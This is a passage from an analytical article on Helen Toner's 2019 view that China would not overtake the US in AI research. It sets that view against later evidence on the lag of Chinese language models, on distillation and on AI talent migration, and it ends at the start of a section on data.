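# Helen Toner's 2019 assessment of China's AI capabilities and the "arms race" idea

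## What Toner said in 2019, and on what basis

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher who works on AI policy in Washington. In 2019 she was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Georgetown University had opened that January to study how new technologies affect national security. In a long interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that July, Toner doubted that China would overtake the United States in AI research. She also thought nuclear weapons were a poor model for what many people were calling an AI arms race, in which rivals build up military capability faster in response to each other.

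The interview came out on 17 July 2019 as episode 61, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, conducted it, and Keiran Harris produced it. CSET's biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, also funded 80,000 Hours, and Wiblin disclosed the shared funding at the start. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, before she spent nine months in Beijing. She has since become much better known. When Wiblin interviewed her again in September 2025, she was CSET's interim executive director and a former board member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

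### The debate at the time

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan. Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford doctoral researcher, summarised its targets in June 2019, when he and Toner testified together at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion*. The plan called for China's AI industry to be in line with the most advanced countries by 2020 and world-leading in some fields by 2025, and for China to be the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030.

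Some Americans read this timetable as a forecast. In Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and that by 2025 "they will be better than us". He too disliked the phrase "arms race". CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary on the Washington think tank's website, said China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2025, five years earlier than the date in the plan. In *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a Future of Life Institute podcast from the month after the 80,000 Hours interview, Toner recalled a narrative from around the time of the plan that China "perhaps has already surpassed the U.S." The other guest, her CSET colleague Elsa Kania, pointed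 out that the plan's drafters had openly acknowledged being well behind the US in some respects.

The American public was also unsure who led. In GovAI's January 2019 survey, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, each respondent rated the AI research of either the US or China against that of other industrialised nations. Ten per cent of those asked about the US called its research the best in the world, and 7 per cent of those asked about China said the same of China's. But 45 per cent rated China's "above average", against 36 per cent for the US, so China was slightly ahead on the two answers combined.

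The most careful case that China would overtake the US came from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, Cady and Etzioni analysed more than two million academic AI papers and found that China had already passed the US in the number published. They extended the trends and projected that China would lead in the most-cited half of papers in 2019, the most-cited tenth in 2020 and the top 1 per cent by 2025. Toner made no such dated forecast.

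### What she said in the interview

The episode contains no numerical estimate of how far China trailed the United States, and no date by which Toner expected it to catch up. She came closest to a forecast when Wiblin said that many people imagine China will probably overtake the US in AI research "just through force of population", as it was overtaking the US economy, and supposed that she thought this was wrong. "Yeah, I do," she answered, and immediately began discussing how the United States attracts talented people from everywhere else.

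Toner's claim was narrower than "China will not catch up". She was talking about research, and she rejected one route to the lead, in which China attracts people from other countries. She could not see that happening without massive political change, though she expected China to get gradually better at keeping its own best people. She thought the US position was really strong, provided the country maintained its advantages.

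Some of the wording that readers may associate with the episode is not Toner's. In the show notes, Wiblin and Harris promised a discussion of how the US could stay "the leading country in machine learning" for the foreseeable future, and of why talk of an AI arms race is "premature". Toner used "premature" to describe treating AI weapons as the core of the subject. Wiblin wondered whether the arms race was "just kind of a fantasy in our heads". Toner replied "Yeah", but said she found it more helpful to see AI as one part of a larger US-China competition, which she considered real.

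Five of her claims are definite enough to check against later events:

- Talent: the US can keep its lead in AI research so long as it remains the place where the world's best researchers want to live and work.
- Data: China's large population and looser privacy rules give it no general advantage in AI, because a given set of data mostly helps with the problem it came from.
- Restrictions: broad limits on sharing AI research, or on the foreigners who do it, would fail to contain the technology and would weaken the US by driving researchers away.
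- Arms race: AI is a general purpose technology, one that like electricity can affect every sector of the economy and society, so the comparison with nuclear weapons misleads.
- Cyber: AI will make itself felt as a security problem in hacking before it does so on the battlefield.

The cyber claim is the most specific prediction in the list, though she said she was no expert in cybersecurity. She reasoned that machine learning does well where feedback comes fast. An attacker could simulate an adversary's software and let a system practise on the copy, learning to find vulnerabilities and erase its own tracks. Robots gather experience far more slowly. Battlefields are also unpredictable, and the enemy is trying to mislead you. She thought the systems of 2019 were too brittle and too easy to fool for those conditions. Another reason was that the US military buys new hardware very slowly but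 can adjust software bit by bit. She did not believe that hackers were yet making wide use of machine learning, or that the entrants in a 2016 automated hacking contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had used it at all.

She also qualified her view in China's favour. When Wiblin asked whether Beijing was making a huge push to lead the world in machine learning, she said yes, and that there was "no doubt" it was acting more seriously than the US government, but she left open how far the push would succeed. While discussing why militaries worry about each other, she said the US had a history of underestimating how rapidly China could develop new capabilities. This second remark makes it harder to read "Yeah, I do" as a confident answer.

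### How she judged China's level

The interview contains little about how good Chinese AI was, which Toner discussed in other appearances that year. In April, on Rationally Speaking's *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence* (2019), the host, Julia Galef, asked her whether it meant anything that China published more papers on deep learning than the US. (Deep learning is the pattern-finding technique behind most recent progress in AI.) Toner thought the count contained some information but that people quoted it without the necessary caveats. Some counts, she said, identified Chinese papers by the author's surname, which includes American citizens at American companies. It was also unclear which country should get credit for a paper by a Chinese citizen at an American university. Raw counts are also a poor guide to quality, and Chinese academics could face stronger incentives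 to publish. Toner's partner, for example, a chemistry student then visiting Shanghai, had gathered that his professor's salary depended on how many papers the laboratory produced.

The complaint about surnames is a fair criticism of counts that relied on them, but better counts existed, including conference figures based on the location of the author's employer. The objection about quality is stronger. Ding told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that in 2016 Chinese AI papers drew 15 per cent fewer citations than the world average, while American papers drew 83 per cent more. But Cady and Etzioni had ranked papers by citation and still projected a Chinese lead, and Toner called citations an imperfect but better measure. Her doubts are a good reason not to infer from the paper counts that China was ahead in 2019, but a much weaker reason to reject a projection of the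 trend.

Her opinion of Baidu, the Chinese search company, also fell "by a lot" during her stay in Beijing, which she described as one of her clearest changes of mind. She told Rationally Speaking that Westerners called it the Google of China, but that its maps had few users, it had no equivalent of Gmail or Google Docs, and there were many stories of dysfunctional management. She was judging one company, mostly on its consumer products, so her view is weak evidence about Chinese research.

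In August, Toner said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that whether China had passed the US was "an extremely difficult thing to measure". She said China was investing heavily and getting some results, but it was "not at all clear" that it had caught up in any meaningful way, and the answer would depend on whether one looked at fundamental or applied research. Her point was that other people's evidence was weak, which is compatible with either a large gap or a fairly small one.

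### Ding's attempt at a number

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Ding, who was close to Toner, built an "AI Potential Index" meant to express each country's share of the world's AI capability as a number from 0 to 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33, which is where the phrase "about half" comes from.

He began with four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he looked for proxies, meaning quantities he could find for both countries, and expressed them as a percentage of the world total. He averaged the proxies where a driver had more than one, then averaged the four results, giving each driver the same weight.

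| Driver | Proxies (share of world total) | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of reconfigurable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them, 2012–2016; start-up funding, 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
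| Index | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

The index was useful for testing arguments such as that of Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, who held that data mattered most and that China's lead in data would outweigh its deficits elsewhere. Ding calculated that the two countries would be level only if data had over four times the weight of each other driver. (His own numbers give about 5.2 times.) Anyone who believed that China was already ahead because of its data therefore had to give data about that much weight.

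But the index had many limitations. It measured inputs and involved no tests of Chinese systems against American ones. Weighting the inputs equally was a starting assumption, and an earlier survey of AI experts had found no consensus on which mattered most. Ding used the number of phone users as a proxy for data because he could not find a comparable American figure for data itself, and he conceded that the index did not measure data quality or the presence of exceptional researchers. The conference figures dated from 2015. Some of the commercial figures were unstable, with China's share of the world's funding for AI start-ups rising from 11.3 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. Others were in dispute. Ding used an estimate that put Chinese AI investment at $2.6 billion against $17.2 billion for the US, but another put it at $9.6 billion against $14.8 billion. With the second estimate,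 China's score rises to about 19 and the ratio from 53 to 58 per cent, so the broad finding holds, but the exact score depends on which estimate is used.

Above all, "half" can't be converted into years. A country with half of another's chips, researchers and companies might be six months behind it or ten years, depending on how easily ideas cross borders and how fast those resources grow. Ding called the index a first-cut estimate and cared more about the relative sizes than the particular numbers. A year later, before the commission, he didn't use one overall score and instead compared the countries separately by inputs and outputs, by layer of the industry and by subfield. He complained of an "AI abstraction problem", meaning that people used "AI" for anything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms. He concluded that China was "not poised to overtake" the US.

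Ding was also not an independent check on Toner, since their agreement in 2019 partly reflects their work together. He thanked her for comments on the 2018 report and credited her with one of its points about data. They both had ties to the same Oxford research centre, and in 2018 they and Remco Zwetsloot wrote an essay in *Foreign Affairs* against thinking of AI as an arms race.

### The evidence she had

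Toner told Wiblin and Harris' listeners that she felt "in no way qualified" to call herself an expert on China. She studied Chinese for 20 hours a week during her nine months in Beijing, and by the end she could get the gist of discussions at a professional conference but could not have given a talk at one. On Rationally Speaking, she said she had had "maybe five" substantial conversations with Chinese AI scientists, and acknowledged that these scientists might have been unrepresentative, or wary of a foreigner asking strange questions. She described her knowledge of machine learning as that of an "advanced beginner", which she said was often more than most other people in the room had.

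Toner supported the talent claim with a story about two friends who studied machine learning at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Both took it as obvious that American companies offered the best internships. Tsinghua is among the most prestigious universities in China, so its students' choices matter, but two people are a very small sample. She also showed a chart on the migration of inventors, but said that patent holders are not the same as AI researchers and that she was guessing the pattern would carry over.

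That evidence would be thin as her whole case, but she had more. She had testified to the commission a few weeks before the interview, and in preparing for it she had drawn on draft reports by CSET's research staff. Her written testimony has official statistics where the podcast has anecdotes. Still, nearly all of this evidence concerns why researchers move and what data are good for. It supports her explanation of American strength much better than it supports any view of how large the American lead was, which may be why she never gave one.

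### What "AI" meant in the conversation

In her testimony Toner called AI an umbrella term for ways of "getting computers to do things that seem smart". Older systems followed rules that people wrote by hand. The boom that began around 2012 came from machine learning, in which a computer learns from many examples how an input, such as a photograph, relates to an output, such as a label. Her examples were Siri, medical imaging, autonomous vehicles and Netflix recommendations. On the podcast she suggested checking loose talk about AI by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether the sentence still made sense.

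Wiblin asked whether Toner considered the possibility that researchers would find a way to build systems that learn language and general principles of reasoning, and can then turn to new areas as people do. Toner said this was "not something that I consider in my day job," though it was interesting to read about at weekends. She said there was a "healthy skepticism" about the idea in Washington, and that CSET concentrated on decisions policymakers would face soon. She thought AI would probably still matter in two years, but wanted CSET to be free to move on if it faded, as she thought blockchain had.

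Toner did discuss GPT-2, a forerunner of today's chatbots that could write convincing passages of text. OpenAI had recently announced it but held back the full version for fear of misuse. Toner raised the decision as a case about openness, because it had angered many researchers, and neither she nor Wiblin treated GPT-2 as a sign of which country was ahead. People now compare the United States and China on general-purpose language models, which descend from GPT-2. Toner's reasons for expecting an American lead may or may not apply to these models, but in 2019 she was not making a forecast about them.

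## Comparing the models: how far behind has China been?

Toner did not say in 2019 how far China trailed the United States, but others have since published many estimates. Nearly all of them compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most put the United States ahead. For July 2026 alone, estimates of China's lag range from a few weeks to six months.

### Score gap and time lag

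Analysts use two measures of how far Chinese models are behind US models. The score gap is the difference between the best US and best Chinese models' results on the same test at the same date. The time lag is the time between the first US model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March 2025, scored 144.0. The first Chinese model to match it seems to have been a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, released on 25 July, which scored 145.3. That is a time lag of four months. By then xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147.4, so the score gap was about 2 points.

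These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch's margin of error for each model is at least 2 points in either direction, so Qwen3 may really have been a little weaker than Gemini. Two models also rarely get the same score, so the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measures the lag twice, once from the US record just below the Chinese score and once from the record just above it. For Qwen3, this gives a range from a little over three months to four months.

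The lag is also shortest on the day a Chinese model comes out, and grows until the next one. Over the rest of 2025, the best new models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek each scored within a point of July's Qwen3, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November. When DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December, the model was about 9 points behind Google's and roughly eight months behind in time. Epoch found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and ranged from four to 14. Every frontier model on its index, meaning the most capable at the time, was American.

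The two measures often disagree, most commonly because a test has become too easy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released in June 2026. The table compares five of GLM-5.2's results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test (score out of 100) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Score gap |
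|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 |
| Writing attacks on a browser's code (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |

The models get similar scores on school mathematics because both are near the maximum, and anyone who relied on tests like that would conclude that China had caught up. PortBench leaves plenty of room for higher scores. CAISI also keeps it private, so developers can't easily train for it, deliberately or by accident.

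US companies also hold back their strongest models, which makes both measures too small. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview through a restricted programme on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its own staff got access to the model or an earlier version of it. A lag counted from launch dates leaves out those weeks. scaling01 guesses that by July OpenAI and Anthropic had finished even stronger models and were delaying them because the law on releasing them was uncertain. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, although scaling01 thinks they spend less time on safety testing before release.

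### The 2023 estimate

Toner eventually gave a numerical estimate in June 2023, in a *Foreign Affairs* article written with Ding and Jenny Xiao, who had studied Chinese language models together. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* reported that Chinese language models were "at least two or three years" behind the best American ones, and perhaps more.

The article was mainly about regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the Senate that if the US regulated AI, China might make faster progress. The three replied that China was too far behind for this to be a good reason not to regulate. They argued that publicity had made Chinese models look better than they were. WuDao 2.0, from a Beijing research institute, had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, and more parameters don't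 necessarily make a model better. Baidu had launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded demonstrations, and users then found that it made mistakes in basic arithmetic.

They also expected the lag to last. Chinese laboratories mostly reproduced and adjusted foreign research, so they would slow down if the leading foreign ones did. The Chinese laboratories also depended on American chips. Censorship forced them to choose between a useful chatbot and one that avoided forbidden subjects, and draft rules would have made them verify the accuracy of their training data.

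Most of this was sound as a description of 2023, but the estimate that China was "at least two or three years" behind had a weak basis, since it was the opinion of Chinese AI researchers whom the three had spoken to. Ding had a shorter, measured lag for GPT-3. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published the same month, he said that Chinese laboratories had matched the model about one and a half to two years after its release. The longer figure might still have been right for newer models, since OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 that March. But if Epoch's index is roughly right, no lag since 2023 has exceeded 14 months, so the estimate was too long.

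The article also warned that Americans have a history of overestimating their rivals' technology, as they did with Soviet bombers and missiles. For language models, Toner's 2019 warning about underestimating China proved more useful.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a side project at a Chinese hedge fund, released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Both were open-weight models, meaning anyone could download the trained parameters and run them.

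V3's main advance was efficiency. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, which greatly reduces computation, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in training at lower precision than usual. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model tried each problem many times, and the training strengthened whatever reasoning had led to correct answers. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason at length in this way without first being trained on worked examples. OpenAI had introduced a model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 but kept its method secret, while DeepSeek published a working method.

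In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek gave a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers only V3's final training. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and trial runs, and it also excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips and the later work on R1. People who compared it with the whole budget of an American laboratory were therefore comparing different things. Still, it was a low price for training a model of that quality.

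On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, at mathematics, but did worse on short factual questions in English. R1 was about level with o1. It scored 79.8 per cent on a US mathematics competition, against 79.2 for o1, and 71.5 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against 75.7. That puts R1 four months behind the first version of o1 and about six weeks behind the full one. But when R1 came out, OpenAI had a stronger model, o3, than any American model the public could use. It had announced o3 on 20 December but did not release it until April 2025.

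R1 was also cheaper to use than similar US models. Investors took this to mean that the world might need fewer expensive chips, and DeepSeek wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). The fall is much better evidence of investors' surprise than of R1's quality. A few months later, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put China three to six months behind and judged it unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030.

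### The 2026 models

DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, shows how much the estimated gap between Chinese and US models depends on who picks the tests. By DeepSeek's own results, it was about as capable as US models that were two months old. In CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), it was closest in capability to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI used a method from school exam design. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes the chance of success depends only on θ − δ. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Very easy tasks, which every good model solves, therefore have little effect on the scores. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task where V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance,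 GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI's figure is the better one on this question. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the scores, which DeepSeek had no obligation to do, and its higher estimate rests partly on tests that developers could not see. However, CAISI is part of the US government, which has an obvious interest in the result. CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do.

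Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better than V4 Pro. ChinaTechNews reported that it reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming jobs by itself. Zhipu placed the model's coding ability between two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found that it was probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release, but its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. In hacking, it matched a model from four months earlier.

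Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported the company's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranked K3 third in the world. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), published in the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*, said that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

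scaling01 calculated the lag on two indexes and got two answers. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 was less than two months behind. On a provisional score for Epoch's index, it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. More than half of Artificial Analysis's index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, at which K3 is strong. It is weaker at hard mathematics, where it trailed a version of GPT-5.2 that was seven months old. Moonshot's own list of 35 tests had no serious mathematics and no hacking, and even there K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12.

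The British and American governments tested K3's hacking ability themselves in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5, though K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts. On another test, the leading US models gained the most serious kind of control over a browser's code in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests.

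In *On Kimi K3*, a newsletter post, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was six months behind overall, and at least four. He added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". Epoch AI's data support him. In December 2025, a gap of about 9 points on its index meant a lag of roughly eight months. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones, but the average lag was only four months. That comparison isn't strictly between countries, but it suggests that the lag can shrink while the difference in ability stays about as large. By mid-September, new American models had pushed K3 down to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

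The smallest estimates of China's lag come from comparing models' scores. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found that the best Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then by 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence also produced the figure of about 3 per cent that circulated in October. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, linked that figure to DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September.

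The downward trend is probably real, since Bloomberg Intelligence produced the whole series, but the size of the gap is much less informative. Stanford University's AI Index put it at only 2.7 per cent in March, well before Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was close to that low and only weeks before CAISI measured a lag of eight months. Converting a gap of 3 per cent into months requires knowing how hard the tests were and how quickly American scores on them were rising.

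Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China's lag had shrunk from two or three years before DeepSeek to two or three months. A 2026 CNAS report, which Huxiu (2026) carried in Chinese translation, put the lag at three to 12 months. Four to six months seems the most defensible range for the best Chinese models of mid-2026, because it comes from the broadest sets of tests.

### How much of the catching up is distillation?

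The main dispute is over distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The US government has accused Chinese developers of doing this on an "industrial scale", and Anthropic has said several times that it traced such campaigns to Chinese laboratories.

There is also circumstantial evidence of distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute, the processing power for training and running models, as Zhipu and another Chinese company, MiniMax, combined. The Chinese companies must have made up for that difference somehow, and distillation could be one way. K3's uneven results are also consistent with distillation, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests as a possible reason for its weakness at hacking. A model trained on another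 model's answers would tend to be poor at tasks the other model refuses, and American companies' safeguards block many hacking tasks.

DeepSeek has answered part of the charge. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company's researchers said that V3's basic training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that they had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models. They accepted that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The denial is specific, but it comes from the accused company and doesn't cover DeepSeek's later models or those of Zhipu and Moonshot.

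Chinese researchers more often credit efficiency and open collaboration. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts also described Chinese companies as taking a leaner, more efficient approach, which may sacrifice some performance. Yet Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who helped found Zhipu, told China Daily that China still needed more breakthroughs of its own, rather than improvements on existing approaches. Toner and her co-authors had made a similar point about the slipstream.

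scaling01 noticed that Chinese laboratories had been improving faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about August to October 2025, and considered whether large-scale distillation began then. But several other explanations fit equally well. It is easier to follow than to lead, because the leader has already shown what works. The index rewards visible skills that companies can train for directly. And the fastest two Chinese laboratories may simply have been lucky. scaling01 concluded that distillation accounts for some of the progress and that nobody outside the companies knows how much. R1 at least shows that it cannot account for everything, since DeepSeek published its training method in detail and other groups used it successfully.

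If Chinese models depend heavily on the outputs of American models, US companies can lengthen the lag by cutting off access. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a news analysis from 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned that the lag may grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be a setback after Kimi K3, but it is only slightly more than CAISI measured in the spring, and Epoch has recorded longer lags. Some Chinese developers were already cautious. Speakers at a summit at Tsinghua put the chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at under 20 per cent, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

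### What the comparisons can say about Toner's view

Toner doubted in 2019 that China would overtake the US, and on broad measures of language models it had not done so by late 2026. However, Stanford's AI Index noted that models from the two countries had swapped places at the top of some rankings several times since early 2025. These comparisons also don't cover all of AI. Gul points out that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes one of the most capable video generators.

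The comparisons also show that the American lead has been a matter of months for most of the time since 2023. That counts against the estimate Toner signed in 2023. It can't count against her 2019 view in the same way, because her answer then, "Yeah, I do", is consistent with a lead of either four months or three years.

Toner was also talking about research, which a finished model measures only indirectly. A model reflects money, chips and engineering as well as ideas, and some of the ideas may come from the other country. Test scores can show that the US stayed ahead, but they can't show whether that was because it attracted the best researchers, as Toner said, or because it had more chips.

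## Talent, data and chips: did her reasons for a US lead hold?

Evidence about researchers, data and chips is a better test of Toner's reasons than model scores are. In 2019 she relied mainly on talent and used data and openness as supporting arguments. Chips played almost no part in her argument, though they now look at least as important as talent.

### Talent

Toner's chart of patent holders showed a net gain of about 190,000 inventors for the US and a net loss of around 50,000 for China. She told Wiblin and Harris' listeners that China lost that many "a year", but the chart, from *Global Talent Flows* (2016) by Kerr, Kerr and colleagues, covers about a decade of patent filings, so China's annual loss was nearer 5,000. The error doesn't affect the comparison, since the American gain covers the same decade. The age of the data matters more, because the filings ended in 2010, before the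 deep learning boom.

Her written testimony had better evidence. More than 85 per cent of Chinese and Indian doctoral students in computer science and engineering at US universities planned to stay in the country. These plans mostly held. CSET found that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the US stayed for at least five years.

That pattern came under pressure over the next few years. Chinese students faced visa delays and talk of an outright ban, and US prosecutors charged a number of Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up a sample of researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, perhaps the field's top conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions in 2019.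 By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

That strongly supports Toner's view that the US keeps the researchers it attracts. But a headcount understates the loss, because one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who returned to China and founded Moonshot, the company that developed Kimi K3.

The US has done much worse at attracting new people. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US fell by 89 per cent from 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, so about half of the total fall came in that year. Fortune (2026) noted that more researchers were still entering the country than leaving it. That net gain was far smaller, though, than when Toner made her assessment in 2019.

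Meanwhile, China caught up at the same conference. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports on Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's study of authors at NeurIPS 2025. The table compares their results with Sheehan and Zhuang's figures for 2019.

| Share of NeurIPS authors (%) | Working in US | Working in China | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59 | 11 | 29 |
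| 2022 | 46 | 27 | 46 |
| 2025 | 34 | 41 | 57 |

The methods differ between years. The 2019 figures come from a sample of 675 authors, while Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference, using those authors' self-reported career histories. The conference also accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so its authors are a less select group. The number of authors working in the US, scaled up from the samples, probably more than doubled over those six years, but the American share fell because the number in China grew more than tenfold.

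China did this almost entirely with its own people. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that nearly 70 per cent of China-educated researchers remained in China in 2025, compared with 37 per cent in Sheehan and Zhuang's 2019 sample. If 57 per cent of authors took their first degree in China and 70 per cent of those stayed, the ones who stayed make up 40 per cent of all authors, nearly all of China's 41 per cent. The two figures may come from slightly different counts, but they imply that few of the authors in China are foreigners.

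Toner was right that foreigners would not flock to China. In the past two years the Chinese government has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants. Yet for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the US in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). But she was wrong to treat this as a reason why China could not overtake the US in research. China produces more than half of the world's strongest young researchers, so it doesn't need foreign ones if it keeps most of its own, and Toner had expected it to get better at that "gradually". Wiblin's suggestion that China might overtake "just through force of population" fits the conference figures fairly well.

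The same pattern appears among DeepSeek's staff. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 (55 per cent) had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some tie to an American institution, but 31 of them had spent just one year in the US. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, Zegart and Johnston added DeepSeek's later papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. The share who had never left Chinese institutions barely changed, at 53.5 per cent.

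Zegart and Johnston also concluded that the US trains Chinese researchers and then fails to keep them, but their data can't support this. They looked only at people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so they were bound to find many who had gone home. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in the US and found that most stayed. The 2025 study also placed some DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at a drug company, which suggests that their records had been mixed up with those of people with the same names. Such errors would add foreign ties that don't exist, so the true share of home-grown staff is probably higher than the study reported.

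In AI, there is stronger evidence that fewer people are moving to the US than that established researchers are leaving it. Some reports describe a mass return to China. China's education ministry counted 570,600 students leaving the country in 2025 and 535,600 coming back, according to *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), an account of a Bloomberg report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. But those figures cover every subject, and many of the students would have returned anyway.

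US policy has probably made this worse. In 2019 Toner called easier immigration for AI scientists "the no-brainer", politics aside. The Trump administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that excluding Chinese students and researchers risks weakening the American talent system more than it harms China. In 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at US institutions had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Toner had said the US position was strong if the country maintained its advantages, but it has not maintained its advantage in attracting talent.

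None of this proves that China now has the better researchers. Counts based on conference papers include only people who publish, so they miss staff at American companies that keep their work secret. Google was the top workplace in Ma and Yang's ranking in 2022, but by 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua had taken the first two places. Part of that change may be due to American companies publishing less.

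### Data

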